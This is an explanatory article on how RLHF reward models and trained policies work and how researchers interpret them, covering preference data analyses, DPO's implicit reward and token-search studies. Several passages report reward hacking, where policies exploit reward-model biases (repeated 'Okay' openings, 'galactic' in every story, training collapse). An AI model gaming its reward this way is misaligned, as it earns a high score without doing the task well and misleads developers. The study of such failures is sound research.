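# Interpreting open-weight RLHF-trained models and their reward models

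## Reward models, RLHF-trained models and what there is to interpret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any prompt and answer a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The language model, which the literature calls the policy at this stage, is then trained further. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method. By 2023 it had become the central way of finetuning leading language models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies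 and colleagues, 2023).

Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished reward model turns a text into a number or the finished policy generates text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such rules from a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

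The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one labelled as preferred. Annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give one answer an absolute mark, and they do it more consistently. To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

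P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 0 would give 50%. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the chance, so a reward of 8 means nothing by itself. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and training gives no basis for comparing raw rewards across prompts. Doubling the original scores, however, doubles the gap to 2 and raises A's chance to 88%.

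Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising −log sigmoid(gap) over all pairs. A pair with a gap of 1 in the right direction has a loss of 0.31. With the same gap in the wrong direction, the loss is 1.31 and its gradient with respect to the gap is almost three times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The procedure doesn't take into account why an annotator preferred an answer. If longer answers win more often in the data, giving them higher scores lowers the loss, whether the annotators liked length or the thoroughness that came with it. Much of the work on reward models starts from this ambiguity.

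The formula also simplifies human preferences. Because it gives each answer a single number, it cannot express a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to remove this limitation. Annotators also disagree with each other, and pooling their choices yields one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and on the label model and loss they used to combine the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such pooling does not recover a neutral human preference.

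### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model splits text into tokens and passes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, through its layers. The output layer multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry to produce a score for each possible next token. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the activation has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries.

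To make a reward model, developers take that matrix away and put a single row in its place. The network reads the prompt and the answer, and the reward is the dot product of the row with the final activation, usually the one at the last token:

r(prompt, answer) = w_r · h_final

The row w_r is the reward direction and the only new part of the model. Every other weight starts at its value from language training and changes slightly during training on preference pairs, so most of what a reward model can detect in a text comes from language training.

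*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The engineers put a linear output on the last hidden layer and trained the model for one pass over 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 pairs came from two public annotated datasets. For much of the rest, the engineers had a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, labelled that answer as bad, and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model. The term "human preference" therefore only loosely describes what such a reward model learns.

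The NVIDIA team also compared reward models of different sizes. Accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. The smaller models relied more on an answer's style than on its quality. This calls for caution in interpretability work, since a small group can usually afford to study only the smaller models.

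### Training the policy

In the last step the policy learns to score well without moving too far from where it started. For a prompt x and answers y that the policy π produces, the standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · average of log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) )

Here π_base is the base model, the model before this training, which many papers call the reference policy. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the policy and the base model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the base model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

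The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only near the texts it learned from. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show what can happen further from those texts. They trained an open 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on the score of a reward model for clinical counselling. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on an external counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. A second run, on short stories, followed the same pattern, falling from 58.9 to 54.8 on a different benchmark. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through a property that raises the score without improving the answer. Such a property is called a reward-model bias.

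Many developers now compute the updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, 16 in the experiments of Baldo and colleagues and 8 in NVIDIA's. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting the average also removes any constant added to all the group's rewards, so the updates are unaffected by the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined.

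Textbook RLHF includes a KL penalty, but NVIDIA's engineers dropped it. They relied on a large reward model and on prompts from the reward model's training data, after finding that unfamiliar prompts made training unstable or made it collapse. Their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, but fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the fall mainly to overlap between the RLHF prompts and the test prompts, and partly to a reward model that favoured qualities in conflict with strict instructions.

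### Direct preference optimisation and its implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper subtitled "Your language model is secretly a reward model", and a short derivation shows in what sense the subtitle is true.

Take the objective above for one prompt, and define a new distribution over answers by reweighting the base model:

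π_opt(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible policy is π_opt itself. Solving the definition for the reward gives

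r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible text. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( β log( π(A|x) / π_base(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / π_base(B|x) ) )

DPO adjusts the policy directly until this formula makes the recorded labels probable. It uses the same loss that trains a reward model, but replaces the score with β log(π / π_base), called the implicit reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made answer A 20 times as likely as it was under the base model and answer B half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, a gap of 0.37, so the formula gives A a 59% chance of being preferred to B.

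A DPO-trained model has no reward direction to read, but anyone with both the policy and its base model can compute the implicit reward of any text. In principle, the same calculation on a policy trained with ordinary RLHF recovers the reward model's score, up to a constant for each prompt, if training used a KL penalty and reached the optimum. Real runs stop short of the optimum, and the result does not apply when the KL coefficient β is zero, as in NVIDIA's recipe.

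### Three objects of study

RLHF leaves behind a dataset, a reward model and a policy, and a different question belongs to each.

Preference data may favour unexpected behaviour, and Casper and colleagues collect reasons why. In one experiment, people reviewing machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another, annotators judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional renderings, and the hand learned to move between them and the object instead of towards the object. A reward model that fitted such labels perfectly would reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

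Interpreting a reward model means finding out which properties of a text affect its score and how the network computes that score. The training data does not determine the answers, because many scoring rules fit the same finite set of comparison pairs but score other texts differently.

Interpreting the policy means asking what training changed and whether the network now contains anything that resembles the reward. Here too, the reward model is a poor guide. In NVIDIA's experience, the reward model with the best RewardBench score did not necessarily produce the best policy. Baldo and colleagues found that the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Repeated patterns also spread into the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before its reply, even though the reward model did not explicitly score that text. Someone who had studied only the reward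 model might have predicted the "Okay" openings but would probably have missed the patterns in the reasoning.

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed several early research problems on RLHF in January 2023, in the reinforcement learning post of his sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He noted that reinforcement learning was outside his expertise. CarperAI, an open-source group, was about to release an RLHF-trained language model, and Nanda suggested reverse-engineering it to see how it differed from an ordinary one. He asked whether it contained circuits (groups of components that together carry out one computation) for longer-term planning. He also asked whether anyone could make progress on interpreting its reward model. He knew of little such work, expected easy discoveries, and suggested that even typing in text and exploring the model's behaviour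 would be a good start. Finally, he proposed training a toy RLHF model with one or two layers, using preferences from a larger language model such as GPT-J instead of costly human raters, and then trying to understand the result.

Nanda graded his problems by difficulty from A (easiest) to D (hardest), giving understanding the RLHF model a D and understanding its reward model a C. The easier grade makes sense because a reward model takes a finished text and returns one number, whereas a policy's behaviour unfolds over hundreds of tokens, each conditioned on the ones before. His general advice to begin with two nearly identical inputs that lead to different outputs also suits reward models well, since a preference pair with small differences provides such inputs.

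### The basic tools

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the stream at any depth as the token's initial representation plus the outputs of all earlier attention and feed-forward blocks. A reward model's score is the dot product of a weight vector with the final sum, so, apart from a rescaling step before the output, the score splits into one contribution per component.

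Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one describable property of the text, such as an apology or a line of code. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples.

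A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find features without labels. It learns a dictionary with several times more entries than the activation has dimensions, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those entries. One common design fixes the number of active entries in advance, typically between 32 and 150. Researchers then name an entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly. These names need testing, since many of the features may play no causal part in the network's output.

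To build a probe, a researcher starts with a property, labels texts for it, and trains a small classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations. If this works, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

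Attribution estimates how much each word or internal component contributed to an output, without changing the component. It takes little enough compute to run over a whole network. But different attribution methods can give quite different explanations of the same output, and some barely respond when the network's weights change, so attribution is better for choosing which words or components to test than for confirming that they influenced the output.

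Activation patching is a causal test in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. For example, a polite and a curt version of the same answer might score 2 points apart. If copying one layer's activation from the polite run into the curt run reduces the gap by 1.5, that activation carries most of the difference. The explanation may still be partial, because other components can hold the same information or compensate for the change.

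### Why open weights matter

A commercial interface that accepts and returns text allows only behavioural experiments. All the tools just described need the model's activations, patching has to change them during a run, and computing the implicit reward requires both the policy and its base model. Open weights provide this access and also let a second group repeat a measurement on the identical network. They also let researchers share work that is expensive to repeat, such as the published SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B language models, which others can use without training their own.

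Outsiders can inspect the reward model from only one of the two runs by Baldo and colleagues. By the end of the story-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. That run's reward model came from LitBench, a published benchmark for creative writing, so an outsider could load it, insert the word into a story and trace the effect on the score. The counselling run used a proprietary reward model, so only its owner can investigate why it rewarded replies that begin with "Okay".

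Publishing a reward model's weights also carries a risk, because anyone can then use them to search for text that scores well without being good. Researchers run the same search when they look for biases in the model.

### Where scalar reward models are still in use

Scalar reward models, which return one number from one reading of the text, are now used alongside several alternatives. In mathematics and programming, a program can produce a verifiable reward by checking an answer against a known solution or running tests on it. For tasks with no such check, a language model can assess an answer against each criterion in a written rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists this method alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards. A third option is the generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing an assessment or a verdict. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications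 for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off in which preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check.

Papers differ on whether preference reward models or verifiable rewards are now standard. In May 2026 *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* still called RLHF with a scalar reward model the dominant recipe. Five months later Baldo and colleagues described verifiable rewards as the standard and preference reward models as the earlier practice, still valuable for open-ended tasks. Both are background remarks in papers that propose a new method, so developers' own technical reports are better evidence, and they show a split.

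*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of large open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the developers did without scalar reward models. Rules and test cases provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics, and training improves both its judgments and its answers. Rubric-like criteria also appear in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), though developers often document such practices only in part.

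NVIDIA's December 2025 recipe instead kept the scalar reward model for the first stage of reinforcement learning, before the stages for mathematics, code and software engineering. The recipe used it again in the instruction-following stage of the dedicated reasoning models, where an answer got zero if it broke an instruction and otherwise got 1 plus a share of the reward model's score. The engineers added that share because a checker that only counts words will give full marks to a badly written summary of the right length.

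Changing the format of the reward has not removed bias. Beam, a 2026 language model, was trained mainly with a generative reward model that compared answers in pairs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the first version of the training recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model, and the developers had to subtract a length penalty to offset a preference for longer answers.

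Scalar reward models are most relevant to interpretability work on open-ended tasks, such as advice, conversation and creative writing, and on the many released models that developers trained with them. Experiments that change a text and measure the effect on the verdict also work on generative judges with little modification, but methods that start from the reward direction do not, because a generative judge has no reward direction. It produces its verdict through the ordinary vocabulary layer, often after generating written reasoning.

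## What preference datasets reward

Preference labels don't record the annotators' reasons, so some researchers look for patterns in the labels before anyone trains a reward model on them. This is difficult because two answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and content at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that small classes mattered more than alphabetical order, but a standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

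Many earlier studies chose a property in advance, such as length or flattery, and measured whether the answer with more of it tended to be preferred, so they could not find properties that the researchers had not thought to test.

### How WIMHF works

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents WIMHF, a method for finding the properties automatically. WIMHF first passes both answers through an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 1,536) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other gives a list that represents how the answers differ, in numbers that people can't interpret directly.

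A sparse autoencoder then rewrites this difference as a sum of a few features. Its dictionary has only 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. Larger dictionaries, up to 128 features, contained a higher share of duplicates and did not predict the labels better. Each feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of the property and negative when the second does. The autoencoder works on embeddings of the text, so its features describe the data. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* instead applies the same tool to the layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

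Next, GPT-5 writes a short description of a feature, such as "uses emojis", from five pairs on which the feature is strongly active. A smaller model, given only the description, labels which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which is a fairly low threshold.

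Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature j with value z_j, a logistic regression estimates

P(A chosen) = sigmoid( α + β_j · z_j + γ · (difference in word count) )

The word-count term adjusts for length, which predicts the choice in many datasets. The researchers then convert β_j into a change in win rate, which is how often an answer wins when it has more of the property than its rival, minus how often it wins when the rival has more. For refusals on LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the change is −31 percentage points, so the refusing answer wins roughly 35% of the time and its rival 65%.

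### Measurable and expressed preferences

The steps before the regression describe what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair differ. If the two answers to every prompt reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, the annotators' choices can't show which values people prefer, however many annotators there are. Expressed preferences are the differences that also predict which answer annotators choose.

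The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on where its answers came from. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four answers expressing diverse values, and these differ in content, such as practical steps versus advice on mindset. Developers can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

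Movva and colleagues analysed seven public datasets. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. In total, 160 features had a description that passed the check, and 98 of those predicted the label. The table gives examples, with changes in win rate in percentage points after adjusting for length.

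| Dataset | Features that predict the label | A property with a higher win rate | A property with a lower win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (users' votes) | 7 of 22 | headings, lists and bold type, +19 | refusing the request, −31 |
| Community Alignment | 29 of 31 | direct, practical suggestions, +36 | prose instead of lists, −48 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 15 of 24 | neutral tone without profanity, +14 | going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
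| PRISM | 13 of 23 | an informative answer of several sentences, +44 | declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic, −14 |
| Reddit (comments compared by upvotes) | 12 of 25 | a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote, +29 | detailed answers of several sentences with explanations, −10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7 of 16 | a verbose, essay-like answer, +10 | fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
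| Tulu 3 mixture | 15 of 19 | coherent, fluent language, +43 | remarks about being an AI, −20 |

The descriptions can be imprecise. In the Reddit row, two features with nearly the same name have opposite effects, and a reader could learn how they differ only by reading the underlying comments. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise looking at examples.

Direct, on-topic answers and structured layouts do well across datasets. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets. A language model marked the same twelve general properties in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on LMArena but was the property PRISM's annotators disliked most. The datasets also conflict on safety. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers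 that deflect unethical requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals.

Developers often train on mixtures of preference datasets. Where the datasets disagree, a scalar reward model must compromise, unless the prompt indicates which dataset a pair resembles. Annotators within one dataset disagree too. The preference for lists over paragraphs is among the strongest in Community Alignment, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs.

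### How much of the labels the features explain

The researchers also predicted choices from the features alone and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random case of one outcome above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672. A logistic regression on all 1,536 embedding differences reached about 0.70, and a reward model finetuned from Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.766.

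The paper's headline percentages compare gains over guessing. On LMArena, the features gained 0.200 and the reward model 0.216, a ratio of 93%. Averaged over the five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain. The 84% measures how much predictive signal remains after reducing 1,536 numbers to about four active features. The 67% also reflects information the embeddings lack, including how well an answer fits its prompt, because WIMHF embeds only the answers. On HH-RLHF, where adding information about the prompt noticeably helped the embeddings, the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's gain.

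Both predictors are meant to match the human labels, and they could be right about different pairs, so the 67% is not the share of a reward model's scores that the features explain. The regression uses the features' numerical values, so a good AUC does not show whether the English descriptions are accurate.

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. WIMHF never used these explanations, so they could serve as a test of its feature descriptions. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The model was told to ignore direction, so if an annotator praised a list, a feature for prose instead of lists counted as a match. The test therefore supports the claim that the features correspond to properties annotators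 noticed, but it doesn't check the sign of each preference, which comes from the regression. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 predictive features. By their median ratings, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### Flipping the labels of unsafe examples

Movva and colleagues tested how LMArena users' votes against refusals affect a reward model. In the pairs where the refusal feature was most active, one chatbot had typically refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of these pairs and finetuned a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model trained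 on the original votes had learned to favour unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

This result is stronger evidence than any of the correlations because the researchers intervened on the labels. It is weaker support for using sparse autoencoders, since a plain search for refusals might have found many of the same pairs. The retrained model still failed more than half of the safety comparisons.

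The same swap changed the chatbot ranking computed from LMArena's votes. The ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), summarises preferences as written principles. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to a list of principles, the constitution. The inverse method infers the principles from the judgements. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm clusters similar rules and keeps one at random from each cluster. A language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the algorithm ranks the rules by how many more labels they get right than wrong. Finally, a language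 model tries to reconstruct the labels using only the top rules, which tests how well those rules capture the preferences.

Good rules could hardly improve GPT-4o's score in this test on AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, because GPT-4o already agreed well with the annotators without any rules. Findeis and colleagues therefore also flipped every label and ran the method again. With the resulting rules, GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels rose from 27% to 66% on 65 unseen pairs, and from 34% to 61% in a larger run with 324 unseen pairs. This shows that the rules carry information about the labels. Repeating the main experiments would cost an estimated $52 or so in API fees.

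To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, hand-picked the suspicious ones and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57% of the labels on LMArena and 58% on PRISM, where the rule applied to nearly every pair. WIMHF's main analysis would miss this preference because it adjusts for length. Choosing the answer with a numbered list agreed with 62% of the labels on LMArena and 72% on PRISM, counting only the smaller share of pairs where that rule applied.

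Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten properties from each method per dataset. After adjusting for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 properties significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When all properties competed in one regression per dataset, the counts were 34 and 21, though Inverse Constitutional AI led 8 to 4 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena's preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown formatting. It may have missed the Markdown preference partly because of the ten-property limit, since Findeis and colleagues had found the preference for numbered lists on LMArena in a wider search. WIMHF also tends to find specific properties, while Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broader rules.

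### Why the labels are not enough

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. The pairs suggest that these answers lose because they are irrelevant. For example, a user asks for an elegant outfit or help with building a website, and the losing answer talks about sustainability instead. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise irrelevance or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it, because the labels are consistent with both rules.

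The same problem affects constitutions, or lists of written principles, inferred from a dataset. Findeis and colleagues stress that quite different constitutions can reconstruct the same dataset equally well, and that annotators may not have followed any of them. Regression can separate the effects of different properties, but only if those properties have been measured. For example, Movva and colleagues adjusted for refusals and found that the preference for sexual content in LMArena data persisted.

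One remedy is to ask people about their reasons while they choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants the reasons a model had inferred from each choice and let them correct those reasons. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, the corrections improved predictions of held-out choices. Those choices concerned moral dilemmas and films. When the researchers applied the method to chatbot answers, the inferred dimensions captured much less of the variation.

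Another remedy is to rewrite answers so that they differ mainly in one property. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, then compared people's choices with those of four open reward models. In a sample of the reward models' training data, answers with jargon were preferred to answers without it 54.4% of the time. People favoured jargon less in the rewritten pairs, plausibly because in ordinary data it comes with other qualities they like. The reward models favoured it far more than people did. Averaged over the five properties, the correlation between having more of a property and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, a gap that the training labels alone could not have shown.

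## Explaining a reward model's scores by changing its inputs

Several scoring rules can fit the same preference labels, but a trained reward model scores any text, including text that no annotator compared. Researchers can therefore change an answer and measure how its score changes. Most of these tests require only submitting text and reading the score, so they would also work on a reward model whose weights are secret.

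Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied the idea to small networks that score moves in games. In one game, an agent crosses a grid and earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from two images, one from before each move and one from after. They then computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The output depended almost entirely on the second image, which was odd because the agent covers the block when it arrives, so only the first image shows where the block was.

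Michaud and colleagues guessed from a saliency map that the network gave the reward whenever the second image contained no visible goal block. They tested this with images that would never occur in the game. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they included two goal blocks and put the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. Both results confirmed the guess. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which tested claims about game-playing agents, had also recommended using saliency maps to form hypotheses and altered inputs to test them.

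Wrong scores don't always produce wrong behaviour. In a version of the grid with two goals, the network's outputs were far from the true rewards, yet a policy trained on them earned almost as much true reward as one trained on the correct scores. The network gave roughly 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal still got the highest score.

### Scoring every one-token answer

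It is feasible to test every possible answer to a prompt only if the answers are one token long. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This required about 256,000 scores for each model built from Google's Gemma 2, twice as many as for each model built from Llama 3.

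One developer trained two of the models using the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and its top twenty included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of program code. Each model also gave very low scores to ordinary words for groups of people, including "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data. That is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it.

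To measure disagreement, the researchers also had the models score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of items. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another ranked "Sports bra" first. The low agreement with people is weaker evidence than the disagreement among the models, because the visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures, whereas the models all scored identical text.

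The wording of the question also affects the scores, but asking for the worst thing ever instead of the best did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. When the question was about the best thing, the scores of nine of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators usually choose the better answer, not the worse one, which may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. They did not test this explanation.

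Frequent words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers adjusted for sentiment, the counts fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest" and rose to eight for "worst". The claim that the models overvalue frequent words is therefore well supported for the negative question but much less so for the positive ones.

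### How far one-token answers speak for full ones

Reward models learn from complete answers, so almost every input in a token search is unlike their training data. A very low score for a scrap of code matters little in practice, because no policy would name it as the greatest thing ever. The highest-scoring tokens are more relevant, since the question asks for one word, but even their scores depend on details such as formatting. The top twenty tokens of the small Gemma-based model are within 0.7 points of each other. Putting asterisks around "LOVE", as Markdown does for bold, raised its score from 4.6 to 9.0.

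Christian and colleagues found that string by searching for longer answers in this one model. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly uses the model's gradients, which requires access to the weights, to propose token swaps that would raise the score. Some patterns from the one-token search recurred. Strings of code scored lowest, and answers that called the question subjective scored well whether it was about the best thing or the worst. But many of the high-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and a KL penalty would keep a policy from producing most of them. The researchers did not repeat their tests of framing on longer answers, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how the scores they found would affect RLHF.

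A token search is best seen as a low-compute way to find differences between reward models. It takes a separate test to show whether those differences affect full answers.

### Biases inherited from the base model

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from the base models. They used 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship), and expanded the three original questions to 54. For questions about good things, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about bad things. The effects were medium-sized, with differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

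The language models differ in the same way. Llama 3.2 3B assigns relatively more probability to agency words as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma 2 2B to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also calculated DPO's implicit reward with Llama as the policy and Gemma as its base model, as though Llama had been finetuned from Gemma. The raw values are largest for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied each value by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token. For the original question, "Freedom" then scored highest, and a formatting mark and "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

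These comparisons are correlational, but Christian and colleagues also provide causal evidence from an experiment in which they trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, so that only the base model differed. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early and then stayed constant for the last two thirds of training. On a second dataset, the two models needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to become close. Reward models built from Qwen, which lean towards communion even more than Gemma's, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

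The remaining gap may be partly due to the training method. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Training all the weights might have moved the models further. Even so, their results show that preference data alone can't fully explain a reward model's values, because part of what the model rewards was already there before preference training.

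### Rewriting one property of an answer

A token search doesn't reveal why one full answer outscores another. For that, researchers use counterfactual rewriting, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and flattery: they change one property of an answer, keep the rest, and compare the scores. The simpler alternative, comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset, mixes the effect of length with that of everything that tends to come with it. Rewriting aims to measure

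effect of length = average of [ r(x, long version) − r(x, short version) ]

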